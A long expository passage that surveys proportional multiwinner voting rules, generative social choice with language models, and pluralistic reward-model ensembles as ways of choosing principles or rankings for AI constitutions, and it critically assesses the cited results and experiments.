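These payments are only a bookkeeping device. Under P3, no losing candidate has supporters who could still afford it. P4 rules out committees that would pass only because some voters have paid too much for the winners they like.

The certificate for "four A's and D" is easy to check by hand. Each A voter pays 1/5 to each of the four A winners and keeps 1/5. Everyone else pays 1/2 to D and keeps 1/2. Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1, and nobody pays more to a winner than they keep. Each A winner receives 60 × 1/5 = 12 and D receives 40 × 1/2 = 20, so none exceeds the quota of 20. Among the losers, A5's supporters hold 12 in reserve and the supporters of each B or C principle hold 10, so P3 holds too.

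The same method of equal division certifies "three A's, D and B1", so all 65 committees that meet EJR+ in this election also meet core+. It can't certify the committee A1, A2, A3, B1, C1. Each supporter of D approves only one member of that committee, so P1 and P2 require each to keep at least 1/2. These 40 voters together then keep at least 20, which violates P3.

A certificate rules out every objection under the core. Suppose a group S could afford a set T that all its members prefer to the committee. To price T, each member pays their old payment for any current winner in T and their whole reserve for each new candidate they approve. Every member approves more candidates in T than in the committee, so they can match each approved winner missing from T with a new candidate and have at least one new candidate left over. By P2, the reserve is at least as large as any payment it replaces,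 so each member pays at least 1 in total, and the group pays at least |S|. But by P3 and P4, no candidate in T collects more than q, and the new ones collect strictly less. The group therefore has fewer than q|T| members and couldn't afford T.

Checking directly whether a committee is in the core is coNP-complete, as is checking EJR. But if an organisation publishes its ballots and a table of payments, any outsider can confirm the result by addition.

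### The harmonic entropy rule

PAV also has an implicit payment system. If a voter with u approved winners splits their unit equally among those winners and their reserve, the reserve is 1/(u+1), the amount that one more approved winner would add to that voter's PAV score. Becker and colleagues show that for PAV's chosen committee these equal payments always satisfy P1 to P3, but they can violate P4. In the four-voter election, voters 1 and 2 each pay 1/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2, so each candidate collects 2/3 for a seat that costs 1/2. The two voters are overcharged for the winners they share, which leaves them too little to claim more winners.

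The new rule starts from P4 instead. For each committee, it finds the payments satisfying P1, P2 and P4 that divide the voters' money most evenly, and scores the committee by how even that division is. The committee with the highest score wins.

The measure of evenness, harmonic entropy, agrees with PAV when a voter's money is in equal parts. With u payments and a reserve all of the same size, the score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u. Scores for unequal parts are defined using the Robin Hood operator, which takes money from the largest parts to create a new one, until the new part is as large as the largest that remain. Each such step raises the score by the size of the largest part before the step. Enough steps make all the parts equal, so the original score can be found by subtracting these increases from the score for equal parts. For example, a voter who keeps 1/2 and pays 1/4 to each of two winners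 reaches four equal quarters in one step. Four equal parts score 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, and the step added 1/2, so the original division scores 4/3. Three equal thirds would have scored 3/2.

In the four-voter election this changes the outcome.

| Committee | PAV score | Harmonic entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and six w's | 7.90 | 7.57 |
| x1, x2, y and five w's | 7.90 | 7.79 |
| x1, x2, y, z and four w's | 7.83 | 7.83 |

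In the last committee, voters 1 and 2 can divide their money equally without overpaying for x1 and x2, so this committee keeps its full PAV score while the others lose some of theirs. The new rule elects it, and each pair of voters gets candidates it likes in four of the eight seats. In the election with a hundred people, equal payments respect P4 for "four A's and D", so that committee keeps its 165 points. No committee can score higher under the new rule than its own PAV score, so both rules elect "four A's and D".

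The proof that the winner always meets core+ copies PAV's swap argument. Suppose P3 fails, so that the supporters of a losing candidate hold at least q in reserve. Add the candidate and let its supporters make room for it with a Robin Hood step. Each supporter's score rises by the size of their reserve, so the total rises by at least q. (If the newcomer would collect more than q, the payments can be scaled back without the gain falling below q.)

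Removing one of the k+1 members is the harder half of the swap. Voters first move their reserves into extra payments to the winners they approve, up to the limit of q per winner. Total payments are at most n, so the member who receives the least collects at most n/(k+1). Removing that member returns the money to its supporters, who treat it as their new reserve. The paper shows that the score falls by exactly the amount returned. The swap therefore gains at least q − n/(k+1), which is positive, so a committee that no swap can improve must satisfy P3. The rule's own payments satisfy the other three conditions, which completes the certificate. Because there are only finitely many committees, one of them has the highest score, so the core is never empty.

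### Computing it and checking the proof

Finding the committee with the highest harmonic entropy is NP-hard, but the proof needs only a committee that no swap improves by much. The algorithm starts with any committee and swaps one member at a time, as long as the gain is at least half of q − n/(k+1). The score can't exceed n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), so there are at most 2k(k+1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) swaps. For five seats that is 137, however many people vote. The algorithm evaluates each possible swap, of which there are 35 per round in the example, by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software handles well. These programs become large when there are many seats, and the paper proves that the running time is polynomial but doesn't report how long real elections take. Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares are much simpler to run and to explain to voters.

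A group working with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has verified the existence theorem for the quota n/k. This is reassuring because Becker and colleagues report that an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found both the rule and the proof in a long interactive session. The researchers began by asking for an approximate result, and the suggestion to aim for core+ instead of the core was theirs. *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, a page in the collection of open problems kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists the solution as joint work by humans and AI. According to that page, Peters doubts that the team would have found the proof without the model, but also doubts that the model could have solved the problem from a simple prompt.

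The theorem also holds for the smaller Droop quota, n/(k+1), provided that a group needs strictly more than that many voters per seat. So there is always a committee against which every objection falls short of the ordinary threshold by at least n/(k(k+1)) voters, or 3.3 in a hundred with five seats. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, had found the same margin by computer in elections with up to seven candidates. They proved that no larger margin is possible in general, but could not show that this one always holds, which the Droop result does.

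### What was known before, and what remains open

The question had been open for about a decade, and earlier answers covered only small elections. Besides the result for eight seats, Peters proved that the core is non-empty whenever there are at most fifteen candidates. Other results limit the number of voters or of different ballots. If a committee may contain fractions of candidates, one in the core always exists. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) rounds such a committee to whole candidates, and shows that the core is non-empty with at most seven different ballots. The rounding always succeeds with up to five. With seven, a computer search found 21,818 patterns where it might fail, and 298 of them needed a new argument, so nobody expected this method to settle the general case. *Nash Core in Multiwinner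 Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) proves that the core is non-empty for up to eight voters of equal weight. It also proposes a version of PAV that discounts very popular winners, so that voters who share one don't lose their claim to others. This addresses the same weakness that P4 exposes.

PAV and Phragmén's rule offer approximate guarantees. Under PAV, no group is large enough to be entitled to a set of candidates that would give every member more than twice as many approved winners as the elected committee does. For Phragmén's rule, Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Lin and Wang that no objection succeeds if the objecting group must be twice the normal size. These guarantees still matter to anyone who prefers a simple rule.

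The theorem depends on approval votes. If voters give candidates numerical scores and judge a committee by the sum, the core can be empty, as Peters notes. A standard example has six voters and three seats. Three of the voters score candidates a, b and c in a cycle: the first gives them 3, 2 and 1, the second 1, 3 and 2, and the third 2, 1 and 3. The other three voters do the same with d, e and f, and everyone gives 0 to the other trio's candidates. At least one trio gets no more than one seat. If its one winner is a, two of its voters prefer c. If it is b, two prefer a, and if it is c, two prefer b. Two voters out of six are a full quota, so they can object, and no committee is stable. Approval votes avoid this because a voter who approves two candidates can't prefer one to the other. A developer who asks people to rate principles from 1 to 10 gets more information than one who asks for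 approvals, but loses the guarantee that a stable committee exists.

Similar problems arise when projects have unequal costs, as in city budgets. The same would be true of an AI constitution with a limit on its total length instead of on the number of principles. Peters reports that the core can be empty if voters value a project by what it costs. When he wrote in 2025, it was still unknown whether the core can be empty if voters only count how many of the projects they approve are funded.

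Researchers have begun to extend the method to these cases. *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) adapts the entropy argument to handle numerical scores and unequal costs together, and proves that there is always an outcome that meets a slightly weaker condition, the core up to one. Roughly, this condition disregards a group's objection if one extra project would be enough to satisfy one of its members. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* defines a matching version of core+, again with a payment system as its certificate, and proves that it implies the core up to one.

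## Choosing a set of statements or principles

All of these voting rules start from a finished list of candidates, but a developer who asks the public how a chatbot should behave doesn't have one. People answer in their own words, and the best summary of what a fifth of them think may be a sentence that none of them wrote. Drawing up a list first can also affect the result, since adding one principle can move a seat from one group to another.

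In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) treat every possible statement on the topic as a candidate, rather than choosing from a fixed list. They search among these statements with a language model, using two kinds of query.

- A discriminative query takes a person and a statement and returns the rating that the person would give it. The model has to predict this from what the person has already written.
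- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the group, this is the statement that its least enthusiastic member likes best. If r is 1, it is a statement that suits one person perfectly and may appeal to nobody else.

Fish and colleagues first assume that the model answers both queries perfectly and prove what a process built on those queries can guarantee. They then test how close a real model comes to answering perfectly.

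### One statement for each person

People in this setting rate statements on a scale, and the core can be empty when voters add up numerical scores. Fish and colleagues avoid this by having each person count only the statement that represents them. Their condition is balanced justified representation (BJR), where "balanced" means every statement on the slate must represent the same number of people, n/k up to rounding. Let ω(i) be the statement that represents person i, and let u(i, a) now be i's rating of statement a.

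A set of k statements satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) for n people if there is a balanced assignment ω of people to statements in the set such that, for every possible statement a and every rating θ, fewer than n/k people have u(i, a) ≥ θ > u(i, ω(i)). Here u(i, a) is person i's rating of statement a, and ω(i) is the statement assigned to person i.

A full quota of people can object if they all rate some statement at θ or higher and each rates their own statement below θ.

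BJR would be the same as JR if it dropped the balance requirement and used approvals instead of ratings. In the running example, with sixty A voters and two smaller groups of twenty, the committee A1, B1, B2, B3, C1 meets JR but fails BJR because A1 can represent only twenty A voters. The other forty are represented by principles they don't approve, and they would all prefer A2.

BJR also settles a choice that EJR+ left open, between "four A's and D", which fails, and "three A's, D and B1", which passes. Four A principles would have to represent eighty people, but only sixty people like them, and the other twenty of those eighty all approve D. A committee passes only if it has exactly three A principles and its other two members cover both of the smaller groups, which leaves 150 of the 792 possible committees. Ninety of those 150 leave out D, though, because a second principle that a person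 approves adds nothing when only one is counted for each person.

This result depends on Fish and colleagues letting a slate contain the same statement twice, which allows twenty people to ask for a second copy of D. They also describe a version without repeats, in which objectors may name only statements that aren't on the slate, and "four A's and D" satisfies that version.

BJR counts one statement per person in order to reward statements that say something specific. Suppose two people choose two statements. Each has a favourite that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and both rate two blander statements 2. The version of EJR for numerical ratings adds up each person's ratings, so it requires the two bland statements, which give each person a total of 4 instead of 3. BJR requires the two favourites, which seems right for a summary of public opinion.

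But BJR can leave a group with less representation than PJR guarantees. In another of the paper's examples, six people choose four statements, so the quota is one and a half. Three people like statements a and b, two of those three also like c, and the other three people each like only a statement of their own. The slate of c and the three individual statements meets BJR, because c can represent the two people who like it, and the one person left without a suitable statement is too few to fill a quota. The three people who like a and b are half of the total and agree on two statements, so PJR would entitle them to two seats, but this slate gives them only one. BJR implies JR but none of the stricter conditions.

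### The process, round by round

With 100 people and five statements, the process works like this.

1. The generative query looks for the statement with the best 20th-highest rating among all 100 people. The discriminative query predicts everyone's rating of it. The statement goes on the slate, and the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings leave.
2. The process repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then with 60 and then with 40.
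3. For the last 20 people, the 20th-highest rating is the lowest one, so the query looks for whatever the least satisfied of them likes best.

BJR holds even though the last 20 people may have little in common and may get a poor statement. Suppose a group of at least 20 people would all rate some statement θ or higher, and consider the first round in which one of them leaves. The whole group is still present when that round starts, so that statement's 20th-highest rating is at least θ. The query returns a statement whose 20th-highest rating is at least as high, and everyone who leaves is among the 20 who rate it highest. The first member to leave therefore rates their own statement θ or higher, so the group has no objection.

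The argument doesn't depend on a list of candidate statements, so the guarantee covers every statement anyone might have proposed, including ones nobody thought of. This also means that outsiders can't check the guarantee the way they can check EJR+, by going through the losing candidates one at a time.

Another practical limit is that the prompt for a generative query must fit information about everyone in the group. Suppose a prompt has room for only 16 people. There might be one statement that all 100 people like and, for every set of 16, another statement that only those 16 like. Within any single prompt, the narrow statement has as much support as the popular one, so the model may return a narrow one every time. Five narrow statements satisfy at most 80 people, leaving out at least 20, a full quota who all like the popular statement. Fish and colleagues use this example to prove that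 no process with such small prompts can guarantee even JR. Even with room for an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed grows exponentially.

Real opinions are presumably structured enough that, in a large crowd, not every subset has a statement that pleases all of its members and nobody else. If that's right, random samples are enough, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, though it grows with the fourth power of k, the number of statements. For five statements and opinions that vary along three dimensions, it is roughly 12,000 people times an unspecified constant, so the result is useful for a national consultation but not for a panel of 100.

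### A hundred people on chatbot personalisation

Fish and colleagues ran their pilot in November 2023 with a grant from OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs to AI. They asked 100 US residents, recruited online and balanced by age, gender and race, how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Participants answered four open questions and rated six example statements on how well each captured their full opinion, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("perfectly").

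For the discriminative query, the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's answers and five of their six ratings and had it predict the sixth. Across 600 predictions, the model was usually within one step of the person's actual rating. It tended to predict middling ratings, but this matters little because the process mostly uses the order of ratings.

The generative query was harder. When the researchers put everyone into one prompt, the results changed with the wording and the order of the participants, and the statements were often bland, probably because the model wrote them to appeal to everyone. So they prompted the model with smaller groups, such as one random person plus the five or ten people most likely to agree with them, and kept the candidate statement with the best predicted ratings. Groups of like-minded people worked best, and four of the five winning statements came from them.

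Each statement on the final slate gives a rule, a reason and an example. The first rule is that users should control how far personalisation goes, and the second is that they should choose whether the chatbot remembers anything. The third requires privacy and data security, the fourth prohibits false or misleading information, and the fifth requires privacy and consent to data collection.

Four of the five statements are about privacy and user control, and the fifth is about truthfulness. Of the 100 participants, 72 had raised privacy or user control unprompted, and another 16 had mentioned truthfulness but neither of those themes. The four-to-one split reflects this fairly, and a slate with five different themes would have been less proportional.

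A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the slate, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximize the total rating. Seventy-five people said that their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly", which gives the headline figure of 93%. The other seven said "somewhat" or less. Several of them didn't trust companies to respect any privacy setting, and three thought that the benefits of using all the data outweighed the risks.

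A group in this sample could still object under BJR only if at least 20 of the 25 people without a "perfect" match rated the same new statement "perfectly". That seems unlikely, as the paper argues, although nobody can rule it out.

It is unclear how impressive the 93% is, because the paper gives no comparison with a simpler method, such as asking the model for five sensible rules without showing it any answers. One of the six example statements, which GPT-4 wrote before seeing any responses, said that users should always be able to opt out, and 49 of the first 100 participants rated it "perfectly". That figure isn't directly comparable with the 93%, because the two samples had seen different material, but people seem to agree easily with statements of this kind. Fish and colleagues also argue that the slate reflects real differences because each group clearly prefers its own statement to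 the other four. But they had assigned participants to statements those participants rated highly, so some preference would appear even if the ratings were partly noise.

### Word limits and imperfect queries

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) drops two of the original assumptions: that all statements are the same length and that the model answers perfectly.

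In this version, the slate is limited to B words, and a group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. Under the corresponding condition, cost-BJR, a group can object if it controls enough words for a statement that every member rates at θ or higher, while every member rates the slate statement assigned to them below θ. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority's opinion must get nine tenths of the words, so a slate that gives the two opinions equal space fails.

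This also partly fixes BJR's weakness with larger groups, because two statements can be joined into one longer one. If the rating of a joined statement is the sum of the ratings of its parts, cost-BJR implies a version of EJR.

The new algorithm starts at the top of the rating scale. For each permitted length, it looks for statements that as many of the remaining people as possible would rate that highly. It adds the best one if it has enough supporters for its length. It then removes only as many supporters as the statement needed, starting with those whose predicted ratings are highest. The rest stay and can support further statements. When the algorithm finds no more statements with enough supporters, it moves down one level and tries again.

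The paper describes the model's mistakes with four numbers. Predicted ratings may be off by up to β levels. A generated statement may have only a fraction γ of the best possible support and may be worth δ levels less to its supporters than it should be. It may also be the best only among statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. GPT-4o, the model in the experiments, often wrote less than the limit allowed. The paper proves that the slate still meets a weakened cost-BJR, in which a group of objectors must be 1/(γμ) times the usual size and each member must rate the statement assigned to them more than 2β + δ levels below θ.

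The weakening can be large. On a six-level scale with β = 1 and δ = 1, the gap has to exceed 2β + δ = 3 levels, so people who rate their statement 3 can't object even if a 6 was available to all of them. With γ and μ both at 0.8, a group must also be 56% larger than normal. No algorithm can improve on 2β + δ in the worst case, though in simulations with 60 artificial people and random errors, the slates did much better than this bound. But β has to hold for every person and every statement, so predictions that are "usually" within one step don't establish that it equals 1. The theorem describes how proportionality degrades as the model gets worse, but it can guarantee the proportionality of a particular slate only if the size of the model's errors is known.

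### Testing PROSE

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) is the working version of this algorithm. It needs only some text from each person and a word limit, so Boehmer and colleagues could run it on text written for other purposes. Three of their data sets contain 80 online drug reviews each, two about a birth-control medication and one about an obesity medication. The fourth contains comments by 41 people on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky, from a consultation on Polis, a platform where people post statements and vote on each other's.

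The paper compares PROSE with four simpler methods. The first prompts GPT-4o for a proportional slate without including any of the texts, and the second includes all of them in a single prompt. The third groups people into clusters and generates a statement for each cluster. The fourth uses PROSE's queries but picks five statements of any length, as in the original framework. Each cell below gives the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people would give the statement assigned to them, followed by the share of 100 test statements that would justify an objection under cost-BJR.

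| Method | Birth control, even spread of ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| One prompt with all texts | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
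| One prompt with no texts | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

PROSE comes first in every column. It also does best for the people who are worst served, with a 25th-percentile rating of at least 3.0, compared with 2.0 to 2.8 for the other methods. The slates with five statements were two to three times as long as PROSE's and still did worse, which suggests that fixing the number of statements in advance is a mistake.

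The margins are less solid than the paper's summary suggests. It reports statistically significant gains of 10% to 40%, but for the obesity reviews, PROSE beats the five-statement version by only 6% and the prompt with no texts by 8%, and neither difference is significant at the 5% level. The prompt with no texts also did better than two of the methods that used the reviews. All four PROSE slates fail the exact cost-BJR condition on these ratings, since a single valid objection is enough to violate it.

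The bigger problem is that GPT-4o produced all the ratings, and no reviewer or resident of Bowling Green rated anything. The ratings came from a different and more expensive prompt than the one PROSE uses to predict them. Boehmer and colleagues report that the two sets of predictions correlate only weakly, and regard this as a sign that the test is independent. But both prompts are supposed to estimate the same opinions. If they disagree much of the time, at least one of them is a poor guide to what people think, and it might be the one used for the test. The 2023 pilot had weaker comparisons but involved real people, which is arguably a better tradeoff.

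### From statements to a constitution

Constitutional AI is a training method that replaces much of the work of human raters with a written list of principles, called the constitution. The model revises its own answers using the principles, then trains on feedback from an AI system that applies them. A multiwinner voting rule is a natural way to choose the principles.

The best-known attempt to involve the public is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023. According to *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the team collected guidelines for AI behaviour from the public through a voting system, selected some based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and then trained and evaluated a model on these principles.

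The simplest way to select from such votes is to keep the statements with the broadest agreement. In the running example, this selects A1 to A5 and leaves forty people with nothing they approved. A stricter version would keep only the statements that every large group supports. It would protect the forty from the sixty, but no principle in the example would pass, not even D. Selecting by agreement works well when people agree, and a proportional rule then gives the same answer. If all hundred people approved the same five principles, for example, PAV would elect exactly those five. The two approaches give different results when there are fewer consensus principles than seats to fill.

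There is a decent argument for stopping at that point. In a slate of opinions, a statement someone disagrees with does them no harm if their own view is there too, but a constitution applies to everyone who uses the model. BJR depends only on how each person rates their own statement, so it would accept a principle that twenty people love and eighty find appalling. The approval conditions don't distinguish indifference from horror, since either can lead someone to leave a candidate unapproved. The organisers could let people veto principles they can't live with, but any veto that a majority can use would let it block the principles a minority wants.

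Editing after the vote can also change how much weight each group's values receive. The 2023 pilot tested its five rules on people and did not train a model on them. If a developer wanted to turn them into a constitution, an editor would probably merge the four rules about privacy and control because they overlap. That would leave one principle on privacy and one on truthfulness, removing the four-to-one ratio that made the slate proportional. Whether this changes the model's behaviour depends on the training. If training applies one principle at a time, chosen at random, four rules on privacy get four times the weight of one on truthfulness. If the model reads the whole document at once, repetition may do very little. Dividing a word budget proportionally may not divide influence proportionally either, since a short ban can affect behaviour more than a long paragraph of encouragement.

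Kyrychenko and colleagues used a method from psychometrics, the study of how to design questionnaires, to find and remove redundant principles, cutting a constitution from 58 to 15. The smaller constitution performed well on safety tests without harming the model's reasoning. The method selects for variety and can run without data on what people prefer, so the number of people who support a principle doesn't affect whether it is kept.

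In the same study, principles with positive wording ("choose the response that is most reliable") matched human preferences better than negative ones ("least unreliable"), but the trained models followed the negative ones better. This is a concern when allocating seats, because two groups could each win one principle and still have unequal influence because of the wording.

### Principles that contradict each other

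None of the conditions requires the winning principles to be compatible. A proportional rule makes conflict more likely than a majority rule does, because it adds principles that most voters didn't choose. In the running example, a principle requiring frank answers to every question could easily conflict with one that protects children.

Banning contradictory committees doesn't solve this. If every A principle conflicted with every B, C and D principle, a consistent committee would have either only A's, leaving out forty people, or no A's, leaving out sixty, and would fail even justified representation (JR) in both cases.

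The generative approach has an advantage over a fixed list because it can sometimes produce a better statement that removes the conflict. People in the 2023 pilot could have split into those who wanted personalisation and those who didn't, but the process produced rules that let each user decide, which both sides can accept. This only works when people disagree about how the model treats each user separately, not about what it should refuse to do for anyone.

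*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording disagreements in the constitutions of national AI models, using Denmark as its example. Each provision would carry one of three labels: "settled" if deliberation produced agreement, "contested" if it did not, and "underdetermined" if the drafters deliberately left the matter open, for instance because the law differs between countries. A contested provision would have a primary text and one or more minority texts of equal standing, with a record of who proposed each and why. A disagreement would count as contested only if it survived informed discussion, was shared by a recognisable group rather than just individuals, and concerned values rather than facts that evidence could settle.

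The minority texts can be candidates for the next revision, and they make it visible in the record if the same group is in the minority every time. But the scheme isn't proportional, because a group with 40% support and a group with 5% could both get a minority text. A group also gets one only if somebody identifies it and argues its case, whereas JR and related criteria define groups from the ballots.

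Choosing a set of texts also doesn't determine what the model does. Beltoft and colleagues list several options, including presenting the range of positions, following the primary text by default and using the others in settings where they fit, or passing the decision to a human. They leave the choice to whoever trains and deploys the model. If the usual choice is to follow the primary text, the majority wins each contested point in practice.

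When a constitution doesn't specify which principle gives way in a conflict, the model has to decide case by case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this to a judge weighing competing interests when rules and precedents support more than one outcome. Judges at least give reasons that later courts can follow or reject. If a developer leaves these conflicts to the model, its training determines how they are resolved, even if the principles were elected in perfect proportion to voters' support.

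## Choosing a small set of reward models or rankings

A developer can avoid contradictory principles by making each member of the committee a complete set of preferences, such as a reward model. A reward model scores every possible answer, so it always determines which one comes first. The developer could train several reward models and weight each by how many people share its view. In the emoji example, where 60% of raters want plain answers and 40% want emojis, two reward models with weights 0.6 and 0.4 would be enough.

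*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build such a set using only the share of people who preferred each answer, without grouping raters or recording who made which choice. The obvious alternative is to group raters by demographics or past choices and train one reward model for each group. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups may supply too little data.

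### Pairwise calibration

An ensemble is a set of k reward models with weights that add up to 1. For a prompt and two answers a and b, let p be the share of people who prefer a, and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward models that score a higher than b.

**ε-pairwise calibration:** the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of answers is at most ε.

The errors are squared, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of about 10 percentage points between the models and the people.

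p̂ depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that puts the plain answer ahead by 0.4 counts as fully in favour of it. Under Bradley-Terry, the same gap means a 60% chance of choosing it. Halpern and colleagues use the order because it is easier to work with and because a policy trained with a weak penalty mostly follows it. With a strong penalty, every policy stays close to the starting model, so the answers users see may not be proportional even if the ensemble is perfectly calibrated.

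Averaging over prompts can also hide a neglected minority. Suppose 1% of prompts concern college admissions, 40% of people want those answers to mention financial aid, and no model in the ensemble prefers answers that do. The squared error on those prompts is 0.16, which adds only 0.0016 to the average. Conditions like justified representation guarantee some representation to every large enough cohesive group, but pairwise calibration does not.

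### How many reward models it takes

A small ensemble can be well calibrated. If we draw k people at random and turn each person's preferences into a reward model with weight 1/k, then for a pair of answers a and b where a share p of the population prefers a, the share in the sample has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected squared error, averaged over all pairs, is therefore also at most 1/(4k), so at least one ensemble of k models must do that well. Reaching ε = 0.01 takes 25 models, and reaching typical gaps of 5 percentage points takes 100, however large the population is.

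This proves that a good ensemble exists, but nobody has access to 25 people's complete preferences, so developers have to work from the shares. With m answers, a perfectly calibrated ensemble never needs more than m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings, or 46 for ten answers. But finding one from the shares is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact shares for every pair of answers.

The difficulty is recognising which combinations of shares are possible. For example, 80% of people can't prefer A to B while 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. Each person's ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%. This is easy to check for three answers, but when there are many, a fast method of finding ensembles would also solve the well-known hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

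### Removing outliers

An ensemble can match the overall shares and still contain an extreme reward model. Halpern and colleagues measure how extreme a model is with a disagreement score, the probability that the model and a randomly chosen person rank a random pair of answers differently. A model is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the best achievable score, plus a margin of (β + 1)√ε. They prove that, for any β ≥ 2, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and removing them adds at most 1/(β − 1) to the typical gap √ε.

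Suppose 95% of people always prefer one kind of answer and 5% always prefer the other. Two reward models with weights 0.95 and 0.05 are perfectly calibrated, with disagreement scores of 5% and 95%. At β = 11 the threshold is 55%, so the minority's model is an outlier. Dropping it worsens calibration by 5 points, within the guaranteed limit of 10, but leaves no model that represents the 5%. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question outside the theorem's scope. If the split were 60 to 40, the scores would be 40% and 60%, and the minority's model would not be an outlier because the threshold would never be below 80%.

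The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In one of the data sets described below, raters side with the majority only 63% of the time on average, so even the best single reward model disagrees with them at least 37% of the time. At β = 2.5, a model would have to disagree with raters more than 92% of the time to count as an outlier, and the theorem only limits the total weight on such models to two thirds.

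### Training an ensemble and testing it

Since finding the best ensemble directly is impractical, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time.

1. They train a reward model on the share of raters who preferred each answer. Most data sets keep only the majority's choice, so this already requires unusual data.
2. For each comparison, they subtract the ensemble's current p̂ from the observed share.
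3. They train the next reward model on these leftover errors, recalculate all the weights, and repeat.

On an emoji prompt, the first model scores the plain answer higher, so p̂ is 1, although the true share is 0.6. The remaining error is −0.4, so the second model learns to score the emoji answer higher. Weighting the two models 0.6 and 0.4 then removes the error. Each extra model requires another round of training, and the process is not guaranteed to find the best ensemble.

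The experiments used eight reward models per data set, all built on Llama-3-8B, a small open language model. The benchmark was the best possible single reward model, which always picks the answer that most raters chose. If a share s of raters chose that answer, the benchmark's squared error is (1 − s)². On all four data sets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than the benchmark on prompts they hadn't been trained on, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

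This result is less impressive than it sounds. Any reward model and its exact opposite, weighted equally, always give p̂ = 0.5 whatever people want, so their error is (s − 0.5)². The benchmark's average error minus the pair's is 0.75 minus the average of s, so this uninformative pair beats the benchmark whenever raters side with the majority less than 75% of the time.

| Data set | Comparisons | Raters per comparison | Average majority share | Benchmark's error minus the opposed pair's |
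|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | +0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | +0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

So an ensemble could beat the benchmark on the first two data sets without learning anything about people's preferences. The Reddit result is better evidence, although that data set is the smallest and covers only summaries of posts. The benchmark is harder to beat in one respect, because it is given the majority's choice on every test comparison, which no real model would have. A single Bradley-Terry model with its score gaps converted to probabilities would have been a more useful comparison, because it can also predict proportions such as 60%, but the experiments don't include one.

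Errors are also hard to interpret when few people rate each pair. If people are evenly split and four of them rate a pair, the observed share has a variance of about 0.06, so even a perfect ensemble would have an average squared error of that size. Sampling noise adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's error, so training on the observed shares still makes sense.

It is also unclear whether the models represent different values. In PersonalLLM the ten "raters" are themselves reward models. When Halpern and colleagues had the members of each ensemble rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, the rankings differed. But the published examples, which the paper describes as cherry-picked, differ mostly in tone and emphasis. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models all favour a cautious, neutral answer. The method is designed to reproduce disagreement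 whatever its cause, so if a tenth of raters choose carelessly, part of the ensemble will learn to imitate them.

### From pairs to whole rankings

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble can be wrong about people's favourite answers. Suppose half the population ranks three answers ABC, from best to worst, and the other half ranks them CBA. The population then splits 50–50 on every pair. Two equally weighted reward models that rank the answers BAC and CAB produce the same even splits, so they are perfectly calibrated. But a policy trained on the first model would be trained to produce B, which is nobody's favourite, and neither model ranks A first, although half the population does.

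Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't rule this out, and that doing so would require richer data, such as full rankings. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that full rankings are available. Each of n people ranks the same m candidates, such as possible answers to a prompt, and the goal is to replace the n rankings with k rankings of equal weight. These don't have to match any individual's ranking, and the same one can appear more than once.

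The paper defines three kinds of proportionality. As before, q = n/k is the quota, and each condition must hold for every whole number t from 1 to k.

- **Positional proportionality:** if at least tq people rank a candidate in their top ℓ, then so do at least t output rankings.
- **Pairwise proportionality:** if at least tq people rank one candidate above another, then so do at least t output rankings.
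- **Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC):** if at least tq people have the same ℓ candidates in their top ℓ places, in any order, then so do at least t output rankings.

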